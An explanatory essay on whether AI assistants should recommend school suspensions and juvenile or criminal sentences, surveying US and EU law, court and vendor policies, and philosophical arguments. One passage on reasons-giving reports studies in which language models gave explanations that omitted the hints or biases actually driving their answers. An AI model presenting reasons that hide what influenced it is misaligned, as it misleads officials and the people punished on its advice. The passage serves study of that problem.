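A language model that recommends an eight-month sentence advises the judge directly on severity, and *Loomis* bars judges from using a risk score to decide severity. But *Loomis* concerned COMPAS and binds only Wisconsin courts. Judges there also read sentence recommendations from people, so a court could treat an AI recommendation either like a risk score or like a recommendation from a lawyer or probation officer.

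A 2025 Virginia statute requires a person to make every decision about sentencing, probation and parole, and lawyers can challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits. The statute therefore allows recommendations under these conditions. It refers to "criminal offenders", so it's less clear whether it covers juvenile dispositions, which aren't criminal sentences.

A lawyer can only challenge a recommendation she knows about. In *Kent v. United States* (1966), a case about a boy's transfer to adult court, the Supreme Court held that his lawyer should have had access to the records the judge considered. That principle would probably give a lawyer access to a probation report with an AI-written recommendation, but it's much less likely to help her discover what a judge typed into a chatbot in chambers.

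Idaho went further in 2019, when it opened the data and calculations behind pretrial risk tools to inspection and barred their developers from claiming trade secrets. The statute would have met Loomis's complaint about secrecy, but it covers decisions before trial, not punishment.

No state seems to have a law specifically about AI recommending school penalties. Ohio required its districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026 but let them decide how to treat discipline. California's privacy regulations come closer by listing "suspension and expulsion" among the significant decisions that can trigger duties to notify people and let them opt out of automated decisions. These duties apply from January 2027, but only to businesses, so public schools are exempt. They also apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Even a large private school would not have these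 duties if an administrator understands the output, considers other information and has the authority to change the decision.

### Federal policy on race and discipline

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all public schools. Until July 2026, the Education Department's regulations under this law prohibited both intentional discrimination, such as punishing a student more harshly because of race, and disparate impact, where a neutral policy affects one racial group more heavily without enough justification.

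The Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026), a law firm newsletter, explains that disparate-impact investigators considered whether a policy's effect was substantial, whether the school could justify the policy, and whether a different policy would have avoided the effect. The U.S. Department of Education claimed instead, in a press release, that demographic data alone could establish a violation. That claim leaves out the school's chance to justify its policy, although a school might well have changed the policy to avoid an investigation.

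President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Reinstating Commonsense School Discipline Policies* (2025), blamed disparate-impact enforcement for disorder in classrooms. It cited a 2018 federal commission, which had noted evidence that some schools ignored or hid misconduct to keep racial disparities out of their figures. The order gave the Education Department 30 days to issue new guidance, but the guidance took almost 16 months. A separate department letter from February 2025 had attacked a wide range of race-conscious practices. A court blocked that letter, and the administration dropped its appeal in January 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

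The Department of Education removed disparate impact from its regulations on 24 July 2026 through a final rule, *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026). The department allowed no public comment period, and lawyers at Nixon Peabody expected a legal challenge (Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*). In December 2025, the Justice Department had made a similar change to its own regulations, which cover agencies that receive its grants, including many police departments and courts (Federal Register, 2025).

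On 18 August, Kimberly Richey, the Education Department's head of civil rights, sent schools a 20-page letter about discipline. Walsh (2026), in *Education Department Tells Schools Race Can’t Factor Into Student Discipline*, reported that Richey considers it race discrimination for a school to evaluate the racial outcomes of its policies and "make decisions based on or because of those racial outcomes". She accepts a neutral policy with mandatory punishments if the school enforces it evenly and didn't adopt it because of race. The letter doesn't have the force of law, but it explains what the department will enforce.

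According to the Bruman Group, a school that does consider race must identify specific, illegal past discrimination and show that its policy is a narrow remedy. The department announced investigations of districts in Fayetteville, Arkansas, and Milwaukee on the same day. It alleges that Fayetteville told teachers to consider students' race when punishing them. The superintendent, John Mulford, told Michigan Public (*When is suspending students discrimination?*, 2026) that the district was "completely in the dark" about the reason.

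Carolyn Gorman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, welcomed the letter. She told Walsh that students find it harder to predict the consequences of their behaviour when discipline depends on anything else. Eric Duncan of EdTrust saw the letter as a signal that the government won't pursue districts whose discipline codes affect minority students more heavily. Gorman's argument is a good one against punishing two students differently for the same fight to balance the totals between groups, but it doesn't address the concern that teachers report the same behaviour unequally.

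### What this means for a biased tool

The U.S. Department of Education once had guidance on almost exactly this problem. *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) describes a hypothetical school that buys software to score each student's chance of committing a severe infraction, then relies heavily on the scores to set punishments. The software was trained on the school's past discipline, which had been harsher for Black students, and it tends to give them high scores even though it doesn't use race. When parents complain, the principal replies that software without access to students' race must be less biased than a person.

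Department staff would probably have had reason to investigate such a complaint. The guidance treated it as a possible case of different treatment, so ending disparate-impact liability isn't enough to defeat the complaint. But the department has since rescinded the guidance, and the principal's defence now looks stronger. He could say that the school applied a neutral tool evenly and didn't adopt it because of race.

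Suppose an assistant recommends one day's suspension plus another day for each earlier referral. Students in group A have two earlier referrals on average and those in group B have one, because teachers write up group A more readily for the same behaviour. The average recommendation is therefore three days for group A and two for group B. A counterfactual audit of names would not detect this disparity, because changing the name on a referral never changes the recommendation. Under the old regulations, federal investigators could have asked whether the district needed this formula, but now they would have to show that the district intended to discriminate.

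An assistant that recommended three days for DeShawn and two for Connor on identical referrals would be easier to challenge, because it would treat students differently by name. Even so, the school might not have intended or noticed the difference. A district that found this gap in an audit and kept using the assistant would find it harder to call the result unintentional. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a district not to run audits, which would be bad for students.

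A name audit seems compatible with Richey's letter, since it uses invented students and is meant to stop race from affecting the answer. A district takes a greater risk if it counts overrides by race and then changes its policy because of the totals. If there is a suspicious gap, it would probably be safer to compare the individual cases behind it and correct any in which staff treated similar students differently. K-12 Dive reported that, under the letter, outcome data can still be evidence of discrimination but can't replace proof of intent. Former federal civil rights lawyers told the publication that intent is much harder to prove.

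The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* that states can still apply a broader standard. Illinois, for example, lets people sue state and local bodies over practices that have a discriminatory effect. The state law matters because the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can't sue under the federal disparate-impact regulations. Federal disability law still requires states to check for significant racial disproportionality in the discipline of children with disabilities. An Illinois district may therefore need racial data to meet these state and federal duties, while the Education Department warns it against acting on the totals.

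The department's position is still changing. In November 2026, the Education and Justice Departments withdrew seven more civil rights guidance documents, including some on racial discrimination and harassment of students, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

### School and court assistants under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates an AI system mainly according to the purpose its provider intends. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. In education, these are deciding admission or assigning people to schools, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should get, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

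An assistant that recommends a suspension for the phone incident doesn't fit any of these. The student wasn't taking a test, and a two-day suspension doesn't change which school he attends. Even during an exam, the relevant entry covers detecting cheating, so a tool that only chose the penalty might fall outside it. Expulsion is more debatable, because a tool that recommends moving a student to another school could count as assigning people to schools. In Italy, students with a low enough conduct mark have to repeat the year, so an AI that suggested the mark might count as evaluating a learning outcome.

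The justice entry is broader. It covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Recommending a disposition for a 15-year-old seems to be a clear example. These are the most likely classifications:

| Assistant | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Recommends a two-day suspension for the phone incident | Not listed as high-risk |
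| Recommends expulsion and a new school | Uncertain |
| Detects cheating in an exam | High-risk |
| Recommends a juvenile disposition to a judge | High-risk |
| Only removes names from court files | Not high-risk |

A listed system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. A court assistant that only sorted documents might qualify. The supporting assistant from the previous section probably wouldn't qualify if a court used it, because it interprets the rules and summarises the facts. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating a young person's behaviour to predict reoffending.

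The Act allows high-risk systems but sets conditions on them. Providers must examine their data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also help users stay aware of automation bias. Public bodies generally have to assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system. A person affected by a decision that the system influenced can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

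These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until the duties apply, a European court could introduce a sentencing assistant without meeting them, although it would still have to follow data protection and criminal procedure law. For instance, a separate EU directive gives children facing criminal charges the right to an individual assessment by qualified staff.

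General chatbots complicate matters further because their providers don't intend them for sentencing. If a court sets one up to recommend dispositions, the court may take on the provider's duties. It's less clear what happens when an individual judge types in a question.

The EU AI Act has banned a few uses since February 2025. Schools can't use AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a camera system that labelled a student's face "defiant" would probably be unlawful. The Act also prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime.

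### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. According to the regulation's introductory text, such decisions shouldn't concern children.

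A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for a school to argue that it avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by having an administrator sign every suspension. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for the chance that a woman would repay a loan, and the bank then refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the woman could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

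Suppose an assistant recommends penalties in 200 cases, and administrators impose the recommended penalty in 196 without talking to the students. A student could plausibly argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The court set no percentage, though, and 196 matches wouldn't prove much if administrators had investigated each case and agreed. The ruling also concerned a separate company's score for a contract, so courts could distinguish it from a case in which a school uses its own software.

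European data regulators had already advised that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2025 case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, another credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

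Criminal courts mostly come under a separate directive on data in law enforcement. It forbids basing a decision with serious adverse effects solely on automated processing, unless a law permits this and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Like Article 22, it permits an automated recommendation if a judge really considers it.

### Rules that courts have written for themselves

Some courts in India have gone further than American or European legislators. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala told the state's lower courts not to use AI to reach findings, orders or judgments under any circumstances. Staff can use approved tools for limited tasks, but they must check the results and record each use. The Gujarat High Court's 2026 policy also rules out AI in decisions on bail and sentencing. A Gujarat judge who asked a chatbot what sentence to give a young offender would break the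 policy even if she ignored the answer.

These are the clearest bans on recommendations, and a judge can follow them without working out how much the advice influenced her. But nobody can easily tell whether a judge has used a chatbot on her own phone.

California's approach is more permissive. A statewide rule required courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. The policy must forbid staff to enter confidential information into AI systems or use them to discriminate unlawfully, and must require staff to check the output. An accompanying standard recommends similar care when judges use AI to decide cases, but doesn't forbid them from asking it to recommend a sentence. China's Supreme People's Court similarly said in 2022 that judges may use AI output only as a reference and must make the decisions themselves. In practice, the protection this approach offers depends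 on how carefully judges review AI output.

### The AI companies' terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also restrict what customers can do with their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including education, law and law enforcement. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights. Its examples, which aren't exhaustive, include legal matters but not education.

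Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids using Claude to make determinations in criminal justice, including decisions about parole or sentencing. It also requires professional review and disclosure for some high-risk uses. These include testing, accreditation and admissions in education, but not school suspensions.

All three policies therefore seem to allow an assistant to recommend a suspension that an administrator then reviews. A recommended prison term is harder to classify under Anthropic's policy, since a judge who asks for one may say that she alone made the determination. Students and defendants gain little from these terms directly. A company can close a customer's account, but it would first have to learn how the customer used the answer. A suspended student usually has no right to enforce a contract between the district and its vendor.

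### Advice for schools and justice agencies

Common Sense Media (2025) advised schools to avoid using AI for individualised education plans and behaviour plans. Both can matter in the disability review, since a team that finds a link between the disability and the conduct must prepare a behaviour plan. The organisation also warned that many products make it easy to send AI-written material to a class without checking it first. Its advice isn't binding and doesn't cover one-off penalties such as detention.

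The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) turns broad principles into a series of decisions for courts, probation departments and other justice agencies about whether and how to adopt a tool. The council then worked through three hypothetical cases, which Roberts (2026) introduced in *Critical Case Studies*. They concern drafting police reports, helping public defenders and classifying prisoners, and none involves choosing a sentence. The same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, whom it affects and how much oversight an agency can provide. For example, a summary tool that is reasonable for an overworked defence lawyer might be a poor choice for the judge in the same case.

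The Federation of American Scientists wants states to set conditions before schools buy AI systems. Its June 2026 memo lists discipline among the areas that AI already influences. It proposes mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems, strict limits on police-style prediction in schools, monitoring after purchase, and state help for districts that can't evaluate a vendor's claims. To show why monitoring matters, it cites a security system in Baltimore County that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

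The memo warned that tools trained on biased records could break civil rights law through disparate impact, and linked to the department's AI guidance. Six weeks later, the department ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI. A state could still adopt the memo's proposals, since purchasing conditions don't depend on federal enforcement. For example, it could require vendors to pass a name audit before any district buys a discipline assistant, or refuse to buy assistants that name any penalty.

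## The arguments for and against recommending

The law mostly lets officials ask an AI assistant to recommend a penalty, so schools and courts must decide for themselves whether to do so. Philosophers and legal scholars have debated this for years, usually with judges and sentencing software in mind. Many of their arguments also apply to a school that uses a language model, though some are weaker there.

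### Treating like cases alike

People who have done the same thing should get the same punishment. Officials often fail to ensure this, and a model could be more consistent, so officials should have its recommendation. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, is probably the best-known defender of this argument. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he writes that algorithms eliminate noise and so prevent unequal treatment.

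In *Using Algorithms in Governance*, a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, Sunstein describes several sources of noise. One judge may be stricter than another, two judges who are equally strict on average may be strict about different things, and the same judge may be harsher when tired. In *Noise* (2021), Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony discuss a study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on a typical case. Only about half of the variation came from some judges being stricter overall, so telling the strict judges to be more lenient would leave much of the noise in place.

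The book also explains why noise matters even if it favours nobody:

*average squared error = bias² + noise²*

Here "bias" means the average error in one direction, whatever its cause. Suppose the right penalty for the phone incident is a one-day suspension, but half of a district's administrators give no suspension and half give two days. Their average is right, so the bias is zero, but each is wrong by a day, so the noise is one day. If they all follow a model that always recommends two days, the noise falls to zero and the bias rises to one day. The average squared error stays the same, but students miss twice as many days of school. Consistency improves accuracy only if the model's average error is small enough.

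Sunstein's claim that algorithms eliminate noise is true of a fixed formula, but not of a language model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question. Answers will vary even more if administrators use different assistants or describe the incident in different words. The argument works best for a single assistant that gets the same facts in the same form every time, which is close to a penalty chart.

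### Estimating a proportionate penalty

Most people think a punishment should be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence. Past sentences record what many judges thought was proportionate, and combining them should cancel out individual judges' quirks. A prediction of what a typical judge would impose may therefore be a better guide than one judge's opinion.

In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao proposes an algorithm of this kind. It would predict the behaviour of judges, not defendants, so it avoids the complaint that using risk scores punishes people for crimes they haven't committed. Chiao thinks it would be compatible with the view that moral judgment depends on the details of each case and can't be reduced to general rules.

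Combining judgments cancels out mistakes only if they point in different directions. If most judges share a prejudice, or if a whole court system is too harsh, a prediction based on their judgments will have the same bias. Ryberg, in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, also questions whether reducing disparity is always an improvement for retributivists, who believe offenders should get the punishment they deserve. For example, suppose ten students deserve detention, and administrators give four detention and suspend the other six. A model that predicts the typical decision would recommend suspension for all ten, which would remove the disparity but also replace the four correct penalties with wrong ones.

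Chiao thinks we should compare algorithms with the judges we have now, not with an ideal. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal we are aiming for. This is a good reply if the dispute is about severity, because someone who thinks suspension never helps will want a different model from someone who thinks schools are too soft. It matters less for some obvious faults, because almost everyone agrees that a student's surname shouldn't affect the penalty, whatever they think the penalty should be.

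### Testing a model, and the cost of refusing

A district can test a model for bias by giving it the same referral under a thousand different names, but an assistant principal would notice the repetition. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, provided investigators can examine the data and how developers built the system. Mirko Bagaric and Gabrielle Wolf argue in *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) that a carefully designed program could be more transparent than judges and leave out considerations that discriminate directly or indirectly.

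The best evidence that such testing can find a better decision-maker comes from bail. Kleinberg and four co-authors trained a model on New York cases to predict whether defendants would return to court. Posner and Saran report that using it in place of judges could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, attributes much of the judges' disadvantage to giving too much weight to the current offence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges who could override an algorithm in bail cases did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

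Those researchers could check predictions against what released defendants did, but a district can't check a penalty that way. Even in prediction, algorithms do better than people across large populations but can't determine what will happen in individual cases, according to Sunstein's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023). Testing can show that a model recommends the same penalty for Connor and DeShawn, but not that the penalty is right or that an administrator will apply it equally.

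Another argument for recommending is that if the assistant refuses, the official still has to decide on a punishment, perhaps with the same bias as before and nothing to structure her choice. Sandra Mayson makes a similar point about predicting crime in *Bias In, Bias Out*. She expects judges' own predictions to be as racially unequal as an algorithm's, so rejecting algorithms wouldn't remove the inequality.

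This is a good objection to an assistant that declines to help. But it doesn't show that the assistant should name a penalty, because the supporting assistant described earlier also gives the official some structure. The argument for naming a penalty also has to assume that a recommendation would improve on that support, and that the official wouldn't follow it only when it suited her.

### Blame from someone answerable

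Several arguments against recommending apply even if the model makes no mistakes. One starts from the idea that punishment expresses blame. The British philosopher Antony Duff developed an influential version of this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, Duff thinks punishment should try to persuade offenders to recognise and repent their wrongdoing. He thinks its burdens should help them concentrate on what they did and give them a way to make amends to the people they wronged.

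Some philosophers have extended views like Duff's to AI, which his own theory doesn't address. They argue that blame has to come from someone who has the standing to blame, has judged the act and can answer for that judgment. A model has no standing in the community and can't answer for anything, so if an official passes on its penalty without judging the case, nobody has properly blamed the offender. Suppose the student with the phone asks, "Why two days?" An assistant principal who chose the penalty can defend it or admit that it was too harsh, but one who copied it from the screen can only defend her decision to use the software.

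One reply is that people who think punishment is meant to prevent misbehaviour needn't accept that it has to express blame. Even if blame matters, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a formal conviction might express it without any further punishment. It also raises the objection that a liberal state shouldn't take such an intrusive interest in its citizens' characters. *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory* (Brooks, 2025) finds three problems in a related theory that bases punishment on blame, and argues that not all of them can be solved.

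Punishment also seems to convey blame when nobody chose the penalty for the particular case. A judge who imposes a fixed statutory fine for shoplifting can still condemn the theft. A school board that adopts a penalty chart can defend it to parents, even if the assistant principal can't change the penalties. So the person who answers for a punishment doesn't have to be the one who imposes it. But if a vendor's model selects two days from the whole range that the code permits, there may be no public official who decided that this conduct deserved two days.

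### Judges who could be judged

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Its main example is the criminal jury. A juror could be a defendant one day, which gives the verdict a "there but for the grace of god" quality. By this argument, a model shouldn't judge defendants or students, because it can't be imprisoned or suspended from school.

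The argument would still apply if a model made better decisions than any person. In a later essay, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that people show mercy more easily when they can imagine themselves in the other role, and that mercy is impossible to automate, even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles matter because of what they achieve, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, strong rights of appeal might help stop the powerful from imposing burdens they would never bear. This reply is less convincing about mercy, which may be valuable partly because a person chose to show it.

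The argument from reversible roles also fits children's cases rather badly. An assistant principal was once 14, but she can no longer be suspended from school for swearing at a teacher. American juvenile courts usually sit without a jury, and the Supreme Court held in *McKeiver v. Pennsylvania* (1971) that the Constitution doesn't require one. Anyone who thinks reversible roles are essential should therefore object to much of the present system too, and might prefer panels of students, which some schools already use.

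### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A person who loses their freedom, or a week of school, should be told the real reasons. A model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced its recommendation, so a person punished on its advice may not learn those reasons.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more or less often, but if a model recommends two days and cites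 the earlier referral, an administrator can't assume that the referral was the reason.

People also leave things that influenced their decisions out of their explanations. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, the officer's character influenced the judges' decisions, but none of the judges mentioned sympathy. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite decision, possibly because they had only an hour. GPT-4o never contradicted its own decision in this way. But when Posner and Saran asked it to evaluate the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, the officer's character did affect its answer, apparently making it less favorable to the sympathetic officer, and its explanations didn't mention this.

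We can investigate a model's reasons in ways we can't investigate a person's. A district could run a counterfactual audit, deleting the earlier referral to see whether the recommendation changes. Developers could also build simpler systems that show how much each fact contributed. Oh wants Korean courts to start with interpretable models like these, and to make reason-giving a design requirement instead of a safeguard added later.

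### Hearing and teaching the child

One argument against recommendations is that a penalty based on a model's response to a typed summary punishes a child who hasn't been properly heard. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them, and to be heard in judicial and administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, and American students have the narrower right that *Goss v. Lopez* established. A hearing requires the person deciding to listen and be willing to change their mind, but a model given a summary receives only what an adult thought was worth typing.

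A full transcript would supply more of the facts, but it wouldn't help if the assistant principal had already made up her mind. The objection is mostly about timing, so it has much less force if she listens to the student before asking for advice and then decides for herself.

It would be hard to tell from students' reactions whether a school had got this right. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley assigned people a work goal. Participants thought the procedure was fairer if they could give their opinion, even when the experimenter had already set the goal. A student might similarly feel better after a conversation that had no chance of changing the suspension.

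School discipline should also teach, and what a student learns from a penalty depends on the student. Some philosophers, including Herbert Morris and Jean Hampton, have similarly argued that criminal punishment should teach offenders that what they did was morally wrong, partly for the offenders' own benefit. Critics doubt that punishment is the best way to teach this, and object to the state restricting adults' freedom for their own good. The second objection is weaker in schools, which routinely make children do things for their own good.

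Another criticism of the moral education view is that many offenders already know they did wrong but acted on impulse. This seems likely in the phone case. If so, a lecture about respect may be pointless, and an apology to the teacher or a plan for getting urgent news from the hospital might be more useful. A model that has seen only one referral can't tell which of these would help, though a teacher who knows the student probably could.

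However, an assistant principal in a school of 1,500 students may hardly know the student in question. Familiarity can also do harm if she already thinks of him as a troublemaker. The argument holds only when she has reliable knowledge that the model lacks and that she can't easily give it, which will be the case for some students but not others.

### What better models could fix

Developers could reduce bias, factual errors and inconsistency. They could also find ways to make explanations more faithful and to gather more of the relevant facts. Someone who objects to recommendations only for these reasons should accept recommendations from a model that does clearly better than the officials it would advise.

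However accurate a model became, it would still lack the standing to blame a student, and it could not itself be punished. A law could make the vendor pay for the model's mistakes, but the vendor still would not be a member of the school community explaining to a student why he deserved a two-day suspension.

These objections are about who makes the decision, but an official can take advice from a person or tool that has no right to decide. A judge might read a psychologist's report or use a calculator to add up time already served, even though the psychologist has no authority to punish anyone and the calculator can't be answerable for its sums. If the judge considers the advice and makes her own decision, she is still the person who blames the offender and answers for the sentence. So the arguments from answerability and reversible roles rule out delegation much more clearly than they rule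 out advice. They would rule out advice too if officials nearly always adopted it without thinking.

### The comparison with probation officers

Courts already accept recommendations about punishment from probation officers. The Harvard Law Review's comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) explains that these officers' presentence reports typically give the court background information about the offender and increasingly include risk scores. If it were wrong for anyone except the judge to suggest a sentence, it would be wrong for probation officers to do so too.

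It can be hard to tell whether a judge has accepted advice or handed over the decision. Robert Carter and Leslie Wilkins reported in *Some Factors in Sentencing Policy* (1967) that Californian judges followed more than 95% of recommendations for probation in the early 1960s. The judges may have deferred to the probation officers, but the officers may also have recommended what they knew the judge wanted, or both may have reached the same conclusion from the same facts.

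A probation officer who has done the job properly has interviewed the young person and spoken to the family, while a model hasn't met anyone involved. The officer's name is on the report, the defence lawyer can question her about it, and her employer can discipline her if she makes things up. A user can also ask a model why it recommended custody, but the answer is new text and may not describe what produced the recommendation.

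Officers don't always fit this description, and their reports can be biased. In *Racial Disparities in Official Assessments of Juvenile Offenders* (1998), George Bridges and Sara Steen analysed 233 probation officers' reports on young people. The officers more often blamed Black young people's offences on their attitudes and personalities, and white young people's on their circumstances. These explanations helped explain why officers thought some young people were more dangerous than others, which influenced the sentences they recommended. Many reports are also less thorough than they used to be. The legal scholar Elizabeth Tiarks told the maths magazine Plus that most presentence reports in England and Wales are now in a short form, and that the risk score often appears with little context about the offender.

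The comparison suggests that a model's recommendation could be legitimate if the judge heard the case before deciding, both sides could see and dispute the advice, and a public official took responsibility for using the tool. If an officer pastes a model's recommendation into her report without saying so, the defence will question her about reasoning she didn't do. The comparison doesn't show that the advice would be good, and a court that already has an officer's recommendation may gain little from a second one.

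### Four policies

An assistant could follow several policies on penalties, and their consequences would be different in the phone case and in court. For the court case, suppose a judge has found that the 15-year-old from the earlier example did steal the car. She can choose probation at home, a group home, or up to a year in a locked facility. The state's disposition matrix suggests one of the first two. These are invented examples of what the assistant might do:

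| Policy | Phone case | Custody decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any penalty | Quotes the rules against defiance and abusive language, but neither lists nor ranks penalties | Summarises the law on disposition, but neither lists nor ranks placements |
| Give options only | Lists everything from a call home to three days' suspension, in the code's order | Lists all three placements and the local programmes with free places |
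| Recommend within a published range | "Detention", from a chart that permits detention or a day of in-school suspension | "Probation", from the two placements in the matrix |
| Recommend freely | "Two days' suspension" | "Nine months in a locked facility" |

Refusing to recommend a punishment helps students who would have suffered from a harsh or biased recommendation, and it protects the vendor from blame for the penalty. But it hurts students with harsh or biased administrators whom a recommendation would have restrained. Refusing makes sense only if officials decide at least as well without a suggested penalty and don't simply ask a less careful chatbot. That seems more plausible in the custody decision, because the judge has a probation report and hears from lawyers on both sides. The assistant principal may have no other advice, but a mistake would affect her student for days rather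 than months.

A list of options mainly helps students whose administrators would otherwise have overlooked a milder response. It could be even more useful in court, since young people sometimes end up in custody because nobody has found an alternative. But the child is still harmed if the judge or assistant principal chooses unfairly from a complete list, or if the list leaves out a suitable programme or includes one that has closed. This policy works only if officials choose badly partly because they don't know the alternatives, and if the order and wording of the list have little influence on them.

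Recommending a penalty within a published range mainly benefits children who would otherwise have received an unusually severe one. A public body chose the range and can be held accountable for its limits, and the model can't recommend nine months in a locked facility unless the range allows it. The errors fall on children whose circumstances the range doesn't account for and on those whose records reflect earlier bias. The range therefore has to be fair, and the offence label and the record have to be accurate. In court, any risk score used to determine the range also has to predict reoffending well enough to justify its influence on a child's placement.

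The model must also provide useful advice beyond what the chart provides. If the chart already narrows the choice to detention or a day of in-school suspension, the assistant principal might choose just as well without the model, after talking to the student.

Unrestricted recommendations save busy officials the most time. They could also help a student in unusual circumstances, such as the one waiting for news of a parent, if the model suggests something that the people who wrote the chart never considered. Errors again harm children, and a single widely used model could repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. Officials may not correct it, so either the model has to choose better than they would on their own, or they have to notice when it doesn't. A district can test some of this for common incidents like the phone case. Testing is much harder for custody decisions, because similar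 cases are rarer and nobody learns how a boy in a locked facility would have behaved at home.

Posner and Saran suggest that AI could one day settle some low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. The phone case has fairly low stakes, but the code doesn't determine the penalty, and a person would have to review the result before the suspension starts.
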